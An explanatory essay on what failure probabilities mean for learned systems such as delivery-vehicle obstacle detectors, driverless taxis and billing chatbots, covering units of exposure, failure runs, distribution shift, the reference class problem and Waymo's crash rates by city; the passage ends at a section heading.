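# What failure probabilities mean for learned systems when deployment differs from testing

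## What a failure probability says and what it leaves out

Safety requirements often state that a system must fail with probability below 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. Engineers have long set such limits for aircraft controls and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Regulators and researchers now propose them for learned systems too, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include software that finds pedestrians in camera images and chatbots that answer billing questions.

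The sentence doesn't specify what counts as a failure, whether the million are images, trips or hours, what conditions they come from, or why anyone should believe the figure. Two engineers who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it meets the requirement, because they have assumed different answers to these questions. These omissions matter most when a system is deployed in conditions unlike those of its tests, because a figure that was right for the tests may then be badly wrong even though the system hasn't changed.

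### The parts of a claim

Suppose, for example, that a driverless delivery vehicle carries parcels across a city on six-minute trips. Its camera takes ten pictures, or frames, a second. A learned detector checks each frame for obstacles, and separate planning software uses the results to steer and brake. The detector processes 3,600 frames per trip.

A claim about this vehicle needs a failure event, the precisely defined outcome whose probability is at stake. There are at least two candidates. A detector failure is a frame in which something that the vehicle must not drive into or over stands in its path, within braking distance, and the detector does not report it. A vehicle failure is a trip on which the vehicle collides with a person or an object, or on which somebody suffers an injury while avoiding it. (The first definition ignores false alarms, though needless hard braking can hurt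 people as well.)

Many detector failures do not cause a vehicle failure, because the detector receives another frame a tenth of a second later. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a similar case, a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in twelve successive images, and further software confirms a sighting if the network detects the sign in enough of them. Missing the sign in one image therefore does not by itself make the component fail. If the component does fail, the pilot is also watching for signs and may still prevent an accident.

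A vehicle can also fail while its obstacle detector works correctly. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and collided with it. Up to nine people were hurt, and Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) attributes the injuries to standing passengers falling as the driver braked. The operator blamed a misread signal and cited night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. A count of missed obstacles or of pedestrians struck would not include this event.

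Someone also has to decide whether a failure has happened. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates the failure from the "oracle", the procedure that judges it, because that procedure is sometimes wrong. If the people who label the test frames miss the same dark-clothed pedestrian that the detector missed, the records show a success.

The next part is the unit of exposure, which is what the rate is counted per. The natural unit is a frame for the detector and a trip for the vehicle. A trip is an episode, meaning one complete run of a task, made up of many inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that a rate over time suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous, while a probability per demand suits an emergency shutdown system that acts only when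 called on. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, give typical requirements of 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight control and 10⁻⁴ per demand for some nuclear protection systems. These two figures can't be ranked without knowing how often demands occur.

A failure probability also depends on a reference distribution, the probability distribution over which it is calculated or estimated. For the detector, this describes how often each kind of frame occurs, such as empty pavement at noon, a child behind a parked van, or a wet road at night. The deployment distribution is the distribution of situations the system meets in real use. The two may differ, and if a claim specifies neither, the reader is left to assume that they match.

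The last part is the evidence. In Zhao's invented example of a full claim, a version of a customer-support chatbot is accepted for one billing-dispute conversation only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. The 2.5% limits how often the chatbot may fail, and the 95% describes how far to trust the procedure that produced the bound. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary programs. The program, the distribution over its inputs and the required property of its outputs determine the true reliability, while the error tolerance and confidence apply to the estimate.

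Official targets can specify some parts of a failure probability and omit others. In its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission suggested an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. This criterion includes an event, a unit and a comparison population, but the footnote that contains it sets no confidence level. The footnote also allows manufacturers to use other metrics if they can show an absence of unreasonable risk.

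### Why a fixed model can have a failure probability

A trained detector that no longer learns is deterministic, so it always returns the same answer for the same frame. Attaching a probability to it seems odd, because chance plays no part in whether it handles a given frame correctly.

Littlewood and Strigini answered this objection for conventional software in their 2000 survey. A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. But nobody can predict all the inputs that will arrive or know which untried ones would cause a failure. Which inputs arrive is a matter of chance, and the program's fixed faults make it fail on some of them.

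For a fixed detector the calculation is a weighted count. Let F(x) equal 1 if the detector fails on input x and 0 if it does not, and let P(x) be the probability that x is the next input. Then

failure probability = Σ F(x) · P(x), summed over all possible inputs x.

F depends on the detector and the definition of failure, while P depends on the environment. Suppose the detector always misses a cyclist in front of a low sun and makes no other errors. If such frames make up one in two million, the failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which meets a limit of 10⁻⁶. On a route that runs west at sunset, they might make up one in ten thousand, and the same detector's failure probability would be 100 times the limit.

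The formula also shows why the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

In machine learning, the same sum is called generalisation error, a classifier's average error over all the inputs it might meet. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this equals the classifier's probability of failure on demand if the weights P(x) come from the operational profile, a description of the kinds of use a system gets and how often each occurs. An error rate on a test set estimates the same quantity only if the test set follows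 that profile, and many do not, because their makers collected hard or convenient cases.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. For systems like this, F(x) is a number between 0 and 1, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. Training is also partly random, so a second detector trained in the same way would miss different frames, but this does not affect the sum for an existing detector.

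### Two readings of the number

Frequentists and Bayesians have long disagreed about what probability means, so they interpret a failure probability differently. For a frequentist, it is the proportion of trips that would end in failure if the vehicle kept making trips of the same kind forever. For a Bayesian, it is a person's degree of belief given their evidence. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses belief about the failure rate before the evidence, and updates it to a posterior, which expresses belief afterwards.

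Suppose a vehicle completed ten thousand trips last month without a failure, and the software, streets and traffic have stayed the same. On the frequentist reading, a failure on the next trip is no less probable than it was a month ago, because the long-run share of trips with a failure has not changed. On the Bayesian reading, it is less probable for any assessor who was unsure of the rate beforehand, because ten thousand trips without a failure are a reason to expect fewer failures.

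Each reading has a practical weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that if probability were simply the share of failures so far, a coin tossed once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. By that rule, a vehicle with no accidents yet would have an accident probability of 0. Frequentists therefore define probability over an imagined endless series of trials. Nobody can observe such a series, and for a vehicle it would require a city that never changes. Frequentists must also say which series a given trip belongs to, and different choices give different rates. Bayesians can assign a probability to a single trip, but the most permissive form of their theory requires only that beliefs obey the rules of probability and change correctly with evidence. Two assessors with the same test records but different priors may therefore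 report different numbers without either making an error.

Safety engineers often need to read a failure probability both as a frequency and as a degree of belief. A chapter on system assessment, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, distinguishes the aleatory probability of a dangerous failure, a generally unknown fact about the system in its surroundings, from the epistemic probability that an assessor works out from the evidence. A confidence bound is a frequentist limit, computed by a procedure that is correct in a stated share of repeated samples. An assessor needs a prior to conclude from a 95% bound of 10⁻⁶ that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 10⁻⁶.

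### When the world differs from the tests

Distribution shift is any difference between the reference distribution and the deployment distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) observe that developers of autonomous systems often assume there is no shift and treat the data from training, testing and deployment as coming from a single source. Shift has two main forms.

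In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct response to each input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector fails on 5 × 10⁻⁷ of daylight frames and 2 × 10⁻⁵ of dusk frames. Summer tests with 2% of frames at dusk give an overall failure rate of 8.9 × 10⁻⁷, just under a limit of 10⁻⁶. In winter, with 30% of frames at dusk, the overall rate rises to about 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, even though the detector's failure rates in daylight and at dusk haven't changed.

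In concept shift, the correct response to the same input changes. Suppose the operator fits smaller wheels, so that a low kerb the vehicle used to climb is now an obstacle. The detector's training examples marked such kerbs as clear, so it still treats them as clear. If one frame in ten thousand shows a low kerb ahead within braking distance, the failure rate rises to at least 10⁻⁴ per frame. Every image may look the same as it did during testing, so a monitor that checks only for unusual images would miss the change.

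Real changes usually combine more than one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues list an American car imported to Britain as a case of covariate shift, since the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ, but the car must also drive on the other side of the road, which changes the correct response to an empty lane. The two kinds of shift can't always be told apart. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the two distributions cover different inputs. For example, if no test frame showed an electric scooter lying on its side, the tests contain no correct response to compare with the new one.

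Conventional software is also sensitive to where it runs. Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 1993 that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Learned systems have further reasons to be sensitive. Training fits a model to its examples, so it does little to constrain the model's behavior where examples are few. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates this with a model that is fitted to one portion of a distribution and predicts wrongly on the rest. A traffic-signal controller can have the same problem when traffic volumes change. Even small changes in the input can matter. Zhao cites a measurement by Sclar and colleagues in which one language model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

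Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and answers that the model learned. A supervised model is trained on inputs paired with correct answers, and it tries to estimate the probability of each answer given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives this as the reason why concept shift is perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to. If a programmer had written a rule about kerbs, a colleague could edit the clearance height in the code when the wheels changed, but the detector has no such line to edit.

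Developers also can't count on training methods designed to resist shift. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes an earlier study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of in-hospital death when the models moved between hospitals. The study covers only one task in one dataset, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from the place where a system will be used.

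### The questions a complete claim must answer

1. What exactly counts as a failure, and who or what decides that one has occurred?
2. Is the rate per input, per episode or per hour?
3. Which population of systems, places and uses does it describe?
4. How does anyone know how often each kind of use occurs?
5. How many random tests support the number, how many of them failed, and what confidence do they justify?
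6. If the number is a degree of belief, what was the prior?
7. What connects the test distribution to deployment?
8. How much of the evidence comes from simulation, and do simulated failures match real ones?
9. Does the number describe one trained model, or any model that the same training might produce?
10. Do inputs arrive by chance, or does an adversary, a search or an optimizer select them?
11. How many copies of the model are in use, and could a single cause make them fail together?
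12. What observations after release would show that the claim is wrong?
13. Which decisions can the number support?

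## Choosing a rate per input, per episode or per hour

The delivery vehicle's detector processes 36,000 frames in an hour of driving. If it fails on one frame in a million, it misses an obstacle in one frame every 28 hours on average, and a fleet of fifty vehicles driving at once would have one such failure every 33 minutes. These figures all describe the same detector, but the first sounds more reassuring than the last, so whoever writes the claim should have a reason for the unit they choose.

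### From the harm to the component

A missed frame by itself hurts nobody, so the choice of rate should start from the harm that the claim is meant to limit and the unit of exposure that the people at risk, or their regulator, already count. Engineers can then work backwards to what each component must achieve.

For the delivery vehicle, take the harm to be a death on the street, and suppose the operator adopts the European Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. Converting this to a rate per frame requires several assumptions, each of which needs to be justified. If one collision in 50 kills a person, the vehicle may have 5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. The engineers might reserve half of these for planning errors, brake faults and other causes, which leaves 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for missed obstacles. Suppose the detector misses obstacles in unbroken runs of 36 frames,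 and one run in ten ends in a collision. The limit is then 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ runs per hour, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ failing frames per frame processed, so a detector that fails on one frame in a million fails 40 times too often.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) similarly derives a maximum failure rate for the perception systems of automated cars that follow other cars on German highways. (MTBF stands for mean time between failures, the inverse of a failure rate.) The researchers started with human drivers, who caused 19,980 severe accidents over 252.8 billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 1.3 × 10⁵ hours at an assumed 100 km/h. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead will hit it only in certain situations, for example when it is close behind and closing in. The researchers estimated from drone recordings of traffic that cars spend 19.9% of their time in such situations. To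 achieve one collision per million hours, the perception system may therefore have at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour.

Multiplying the miss rate by 19.9% assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous traffic than in safe traffic. Spray from a lorry would violate this assumption, because it is thickest when the gap to the lorry is shortest.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) offer a more general template. They treat the tolerable probability of a crash as a "risk budget" and divide it among hazardous situations, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. For each situation they multiply three quantities: how often it occurs, how often the perception system then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and how often a crash follows. They split the second quantity by conditions such as rain or poor light. The final step converts the rate of error sequences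 into a rate of errors in single frames, and simple multiplication can give a badly wrong result at this step.

### Converting between units

Suppose a system processes n inputs and fails on each with probability p. The expected number of failures is np, whether or not the failures are related. The probability of at least one failure is a different quantity, and it does depend on how they are related. If the failures are independent, it is

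1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of n inputs has failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure is at most np, whether or not the failures are independent. This is because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

With p = 10⁻⁶, the probability that a trip of 3,600 frames contains a failure is at most 0.0036. If failures were independent, it would be 0.00359, which is very close to the limit. For an hour the limit is 0.036. After a million frames, or nearly 28 hours, the limit reaches 1 and is no longer useful, while the formula for independent failures gives 0.63.

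The true probability may also be far below np. In the extreme case, the detector fails on either every frame of a trip or none, and the probability that a trip contains a failure is then only 10⁻⁶. Unless we know how failures cluster within trips, the rate per frame leaves the rate per trip uncertain by a factor of 3,600.

The same arithmetic in reverse can produce very strict per-frame limits. If a vehicle must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ detector failures per hour, and every failing frame counts as one failure, the detector must fail on fewer than about one in 36 trillion frames (2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴).

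### When failures come in runs

An obstacle that the detector misses in one frame will look much the same a tenth of a second later, so the detector will probably miss it again. Dividing the number of failing frames by the average length of a run of failures gives the number of separate runs. If runs average 36 frames, 0.036 failing frames per hour is 0.001 runs per hour, or one every thousand hours.

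This is less comforting than it looks, because a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels 18 metres during a run of 36 missed frames, which lasts 3.6 seconds. It travels only half a metre during an isolated missed frame.

Suppose the planning software can cope with one missed frame but not with two in succession. An engineer who treats frames as independent would put the chance of two successive misses at 10⁻¹², which gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ such pairs per hour. If the misses come in runs of 36, the software meets a run it cannot cope with 0.001 times per hour, nearly 28,000 times as often. Assuming independence can therefore greatly underestimate the risk when harm requires several misses in a row, though it is cautious when a single miss is enough.

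Some experimental evidence supports paying attention to runs of missed detections. In the simulated car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the share of drives without a collision rose with the frequency of detection, but only until the system detected the other vehicle about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Even a system that rarely detected the other vehicle could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. Yet *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) points out that metrics for image classifiers typically treat each frame separately.

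Data from Oboril and colleagues illustrate how much the counting rule can matter. They ran a laser-based detector on 25,200 recorded frames, equivalent to 1.4 hours of driving, and found three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Counting every frame gives 12.1 failures per hour, from which they calculated a collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once gives 2.1 failures per hour and, by the same method, a collision about every 2.3 hours. Both results are very poor, but the researchers used this academic detector only to illustrate the method, and three misses are too few to support a firm estimate. They acknowledge the counting problem, noting that in 1,000 frames, one 500-frame miss and a hundred five-frame misses would both give an error rate of 0.5, although their effects on the road would be very different.

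Whether errors come in runs depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues consider a car that waits to turn left and repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain may be independent from one frame to the next, but an unusually reflective surface on the oncoming car causes errors in every frame. Suppose the detector misplaces cars in 1% of frames and a dangerous turn requires four errors in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of an error in all of any given four frames is 10⁻⁸. If they occur because one car in a hundred has such a surface, the probability is 1%. The template therefore allows a different conversion formula for each condition.

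For the delivery vehicle, it would be better to define a detector failure as a run of frame errors longer than the vehicle can tolerate, and to count those runs directly. This requires continuous recordings, because a test set of unconnected images can be used to estimate the failure rate per frame but not how long failures last.

### The units in existing rules

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with one scale for functions that rarely have to act and another for those that act often or continuously. According to the testing company Intertek (2026), a function at the strictest level must fail on fewer than 10⁻⁴ of demands on the first scale, or have fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour on the second. The first figure is an average over the moments when a demand might arrive, including those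 when a fault is present but the next inspection has not yet revealed it, and the second is an average over hours of operation.

Converting between the two requires the demand rate. The automation company Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for functions that rarely act:

probability of failure on demand = hazard rate ÷ demand rate.

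If a demand comes once in ten years and society will tolerate one accident in 100,000 years, the function may fail on at most one demand in 10,000.

The two scales agree only when a demand comes about every 10,000 hours, or 14 months. A function that fails on one demand in 20,000 meets the strictest level on the first scale. If a demand comes every day, the same function produces about 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which meets only the weakest level on the second. A delivery vehicle encounters obstacles many times a day, so its makers can't use the limit set for an emergency valve that may sit idle for years.

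*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines the average probability of a failure condition per flight hour as the number of times it is expected to occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total operating hours. In practice, engineers describe an average flight, calculate the probability of the failure on it, and divide by the flight's length. If a fault can stay hidden from one flight to the next, it becomes more likely with time, so they average the probability over all the flights in the relevant period before dividing.

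The average length of an episode can vary a great deal. The FAA lists standard probabilities for some events both per flight and per flight hour. A lavatory fire has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which implies an average flight of 1.7 hours. The figures for exceeding the maximum operating speed imply an average of 6.7 hours. The two pairs of figures come from different studies, presumably of different flights, so using the flight length from one pair to convert a probability from the other would give a result wrong by a factor of four.

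An hourly average can also hide a dangerous phase. Suppose a landing system has a 10⁻⁸ probability of catastrophic failure per flight. Dividing by the duration of a ten-hour flight gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is about the limit for catastrophic failures. But the aircraft is at risk from this failure only while it lands, so a longer flight lowers the hourly figure without making the landing safer. For such cases the FAA applies the limit per flight and has engineers divide by one hour, whatever the real duration. The result is 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

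The European Commission's criterion for automated vehicles counts deaths, so a crash that kills three people counts three times. It averages over all hours of operation, whether the vehicle is on an empty road or beside a school. If the delivery vehicle spent 3% of its time at crossings and all its fatal accidents happened there, an overall rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would mean 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at crossings. If waiting counted as operation, the operator could halve the overall rate by leaving each vehicle switched on at the kerb for as long as it drives. The regulation guards against some of this by also requiring manufacturers to show that the system does not increase risk, compared with manual driving, in each safety-relevant scenario.

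Manufacturers may choose another unit. Guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) lists injury rate, collision rate and energy of impact as possible measures. It also lets manufacturers split a target into parts and test each separately, provided that the parts' failures are to some degree statistically independent and that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once.

A rate per trip requires a definition of a trip. For cars that park themselves, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines a trip as lasting from the safety checks before the system starts until the system switches off. Under a looser definition, a collision as the car pulled away might not count as part of any trip.

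### Mixing units in one argument

Safety arguments often contain several units, and it is easy to leave out the steps that connect them. Salay and colleagues describe an earlier template for such arguments that contained two sample claims. One was that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other was that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them. The template did not explain how the second affects the first. Explaining this would require at least the number of traffic lights per mile, the number of images of each light, and how often a missed light leads to a crash.

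Two failure rates can both be given "per frame" and still have different denominators. If one frame in a thousand shows an obstacle in the vehicle's path, a detector that misses obstacles in 10⁻⁶ of all frames misses them in 10⁻³ of the frames that contain one. A supplier who tests only on frames with obstacles would report 10⁻³ "per frame", and a customer who needs 10⁻⁶ over all frames might reject a detector that meets the requirement. A supplier's figure of 10⁻⁶ over all frames could also lead the customer to accept a detector that falls short. If obstacles appeared in ten times as many frames on the customer's streets, and the detector still missed them in 10⁻³ of those frames, it would fail in 10⁻⁵ of all frames.

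Some mistakes with units are slips. Oboril and colleagues report their measured rate as 12.1 errors per second, but 17 frames in 5,040 seconds is 12.1 per hour. Their introduction gives a requirement of 10⁻⁵ with no unit, while their conclusion gives it per hour. Their recordings have five frames per second, so a reader who took the requirement to be per frame would allow 18,000 times as many errors. Writing the unit beside every number and checking that the units cancel at each step would catch most errors of this kind.

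### Responses, conversations and tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task through a series of messages and actions. Its failure rate can be stated in several units, such as per response, per conversation or per task. Suppose a company uses an agent to settle billing disputes and counts a response as a failure if it reveals another customer's details. The agent fails on one response in 100,000. A conversation contains eight responses, a dispute takes two and a half conversations on average, and the company handles 500,000 disputes a year.

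| Unit | Responses per unit | Expected failing responses | Expected affected conversations, at four failing responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0000025 |
| Conversation | 8 | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
| Dispute | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| Year of total use | 10 million | 100 | 25 |

The last column allows for runs of failures. A language model bases each response on the conversation so far, so once the agent has opened the wrong account, it may keep revealing that account's details until somebody notices.

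The harm again determines which row to use. A developer comparing two versions of the model may want the rate per response. A customer cares about their own dispute, and a privacy regulator may care about how many people are affected in a year. Zhao's invented acceptance rule for a billing chatbot allows serious failures in up to 2.5% of conversations. That might seem strict enough to a customer with one dispute, but at this company's volume it would permit 31,250 conversations with serious failures a year.

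For some harms a single failure anywhere is too many, for example if the model gives one user workable instructions for a weapon. The natural unit is then a year of total use. To keep the expected number of such failures to one per century at 10 million responses a year, the model would have to fail on no more than 10⁻⁹ of responses. (The expected number does not reveal whether the failures would arrive singly or all together, which matters when every conversation relies on the same model.)

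Conversations also differ in length, so an average depends on whether responses or conversations get equal weight. For example, nine conversations might have two responses each and no failures, while a tenth has 82 responses, eight of them bad. The failure rate is then 8% per response, and 10% of conversations contain a failure. But if an evaluator calculates the share of bad responses in each conversation and averages the ten shares, the result is only about 1%. Reporting "a 1% failure rate" without describing the calculation could hide most of the failures in long conversations.

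The error rate per action is a less reliable guide to the failure rate per task when tasks are longer. If an agent takes 200 actions and gets one in a thousand wrong on average, the probability of at least one error is at most 20%, or about 18% if errors are independent. The probability that the task fails may be lower, because the agent can notice an error and undo it. An early mistake may also ruin the rest of the task, so a low error rate per action can accompany a high failure rate per task. If the claim is about tasks, it is safer to run whole tasks and count the failures.

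A rate per task still needs a stated task length, just as the aviation figure needs an average flight length. If customers start bringing disputes that take 100 responses instead of 20, the expected number of failing responses per dispute rises fivefold, even if the rate per response stays the same.

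## Choosing the population that the rate describes

A failure rate per trip is an average over some population of trips, and any single trip belongs to many populations. Suppose a driverless taxi has a collision on one in ten million dry trips (10⁻⁷) and on nine in 100,000 trips in heavy rain (9 × 10⁻⁵). If 99% of its trips are dry and 1% are in heavy rain, the overall rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 9 × 10⁻⁵ = 9.99 × 10⁻⁷,

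which is just under one in a million. But no trip carries that risk. A dry trip is a tenth as risky as the average, and a trip in heavy rain is 90 times as risky.

A passenger deciding whether to ride home through a storm needs the collision rate in heavy rain, about one in 11,000 trips, and the risk of whatever they would do instead in the same storm. An operator budgeting for ten million trips a year can use the overall rate and expect ten collisions. To decide whether to suspend the service in heavy rain, the operator needs the separate rates. Based on those, suspension would cancel 1% of trips and prevent nine of the ten collisions.

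A regulator who wants to limit the total number of collisions can also start from the overall rate. But if the operator applies to expand into a city where 5% of trips are in heavy rain, the overall rate there would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, which can be calculated only from the separate rates. The regulator may also want a limit for heavy rain, because very safe dry trips can offset dangerous wet ones in an average, and people who have to travel in all weathers bear more of the risk.

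### The reference class problem

A reference class is the population in which we place a single case to give it a probability. The logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing one in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person or event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes. One of Venn's examples was John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. His chance of reaching sixty-one depends on whether we count him among Englishmen of his age or among people with tuberculosis.

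Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist (*The Theory of Probability*, 1949, quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem*, 2014). For the trip through the storm, this favours the rate in heavy rain over the rate for all trips. But suppose the storm comes at night, and the operator has good statistics for heavy rain and for night driving but hardly any for the two together. Neither class contains the other, so the rule doesn't determine which to use. It also doesn't specify how many trips are needed for statistics to be reliable.

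*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, not only frequentism. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which an event happens, so it depends on how we divide up the cases. On the logical interpretation, it measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, so it depends on which evidence we include. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and a taxi on a road is a different set-up from a taxi on a wet road. Subjectivists who base their beliefs on known frequencies must decide which frequencies to use. Those who accept any consistent set of beliefs avoid the problem, but Hájek objects that their theory doesn't make clear why anyone should act on the resulting numbers.

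Hájek responds by treating all probability as conditional. The probability of a collision given heavy rain is 9 × 10⁻⁵, and the probability given only that a trip takes place is about 10⁻⁶. Both are correct, and there is no unconditional probability for engineers to discover. This removes the apparent contradiction, but the passenger still doesn't know which figure to act on.

*The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the problem by restating propensities in terms of causes and decisions. Causal knowledge helps. Rain can blind a camera but the colour of the taxi's seats can't, so nobody needs a separate rate for each seat colour. But causal knowledge doesn't supply the missing statistics for rain at night. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that changing the interpretation of probability doesn't solve the problem, because the hard part is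 deciding which objective facts should constrain our beliefs. In a dispute about legal evidence, *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) concedes that the problem arises everywhere, but denies that formal analysis requires a uniquely correct class. An analyst can choose the class by judgment and then calculate. This seems workable for safety engineering too, as long as engineers state and defend their choice.

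### Narrow classes and broad ones

Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes can't continue indefinitely. Applied to a class C alone, the earlier formula for a fixed detector's failure probability becomes

Σ F(x) · P(x) ÷ Σ P(x), with both sums over the inputs in C.

If C contains a single exact frame, its probability P(x) cancels and leaves F(x), which is 1 if the detector fails on that frame and 0 if it does not. The narrowest classes therefore have no intermediate failure rates at all. A rate such as 10⁻⁶ exists only because the class groups together frames on which the detector succeeds and frames on which it fails, and nobody knows in advance which are which. (Systems whose answers are partly random, such as most language models, are the exception.)

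Narrow classes also contain little data. A million test trips with the taxi's mix of weather would include 10,000 in heavy rain, and the expected number of collisions among those is 0.9. There is a 41% chance that the test would record no collisions in heavy rain, even though it is the most dangerous class. Ten yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness and roadworks, would divide the million trips into 1,024 classes with fewer than a thousand trips each on average.

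An ideal class could not be divided into groups with different failure rates. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that finite data can't confirm this, because it must hold for every possible division of the data. The paper argues that the prospects are better for systems that predict many cases. If two risk models disagree about many trips, those trips form a class of their own, and their failure rate will eventually show that at least one model is wrong. For failures as rare as one in a million, though, this might take millions of disputed trips.

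Insurers often compromise by credibility weighting, which averages the rate in a narrow class with the rate in a broader one and gives the narrow class more weight as its data accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this to driverless cars that move into new conditions. Suppose the taxi has three collisions in its first 10,000 trips in heavy rain in a new city, a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 9 × 10⁻⁵ in heavy rain elsewhere. With a weight of one quarter on the new city, the estimate is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The broader class has to be chosen sensibly, because averaging with the rate for all trips, most of them dry, would make heavy rain look much safer than it is.

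### Waymo's crash rates by city and crash type

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes data that show the effect of these choices. Through June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its safety data page compares their crash rates with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than freeways) in the same areas. The rates below are for crashes in which anyone was hurt, per million miles.

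| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Human rates vary more between cities than Waymo's do. Waymo has more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its advantage over humans is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is 3.4 times the one in Phoenix. The benchmark of 3.77 for all areas is an average of the five cities' benchmarks, weighted by the miles Waymo drove in each, so it doesn't describe any one city.

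Rates also differ by type of crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The pattern has persisted over 271.3 million miles of Waymo driving. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes of this type over that distance, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%.

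For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, Waymo's overall reduction is 95%, and in both Los Angeles and Atlanta it is 100%, because Waymo had no such crashes there. The Los Angeles result is stronger evidence. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about ten of these crashes in Los Angeles, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. In Atlanta it would have had about two, and the chance of seeing none would be 15%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven enough miles for a useful comparison.

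The human figures are also estimates. Drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo's injury benchmark raises the police count by 47%, on the assumption that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark for airbag deployments has no such correction, and the reduction in those crashes is also 82%.

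### Matching humans to the same places and hours

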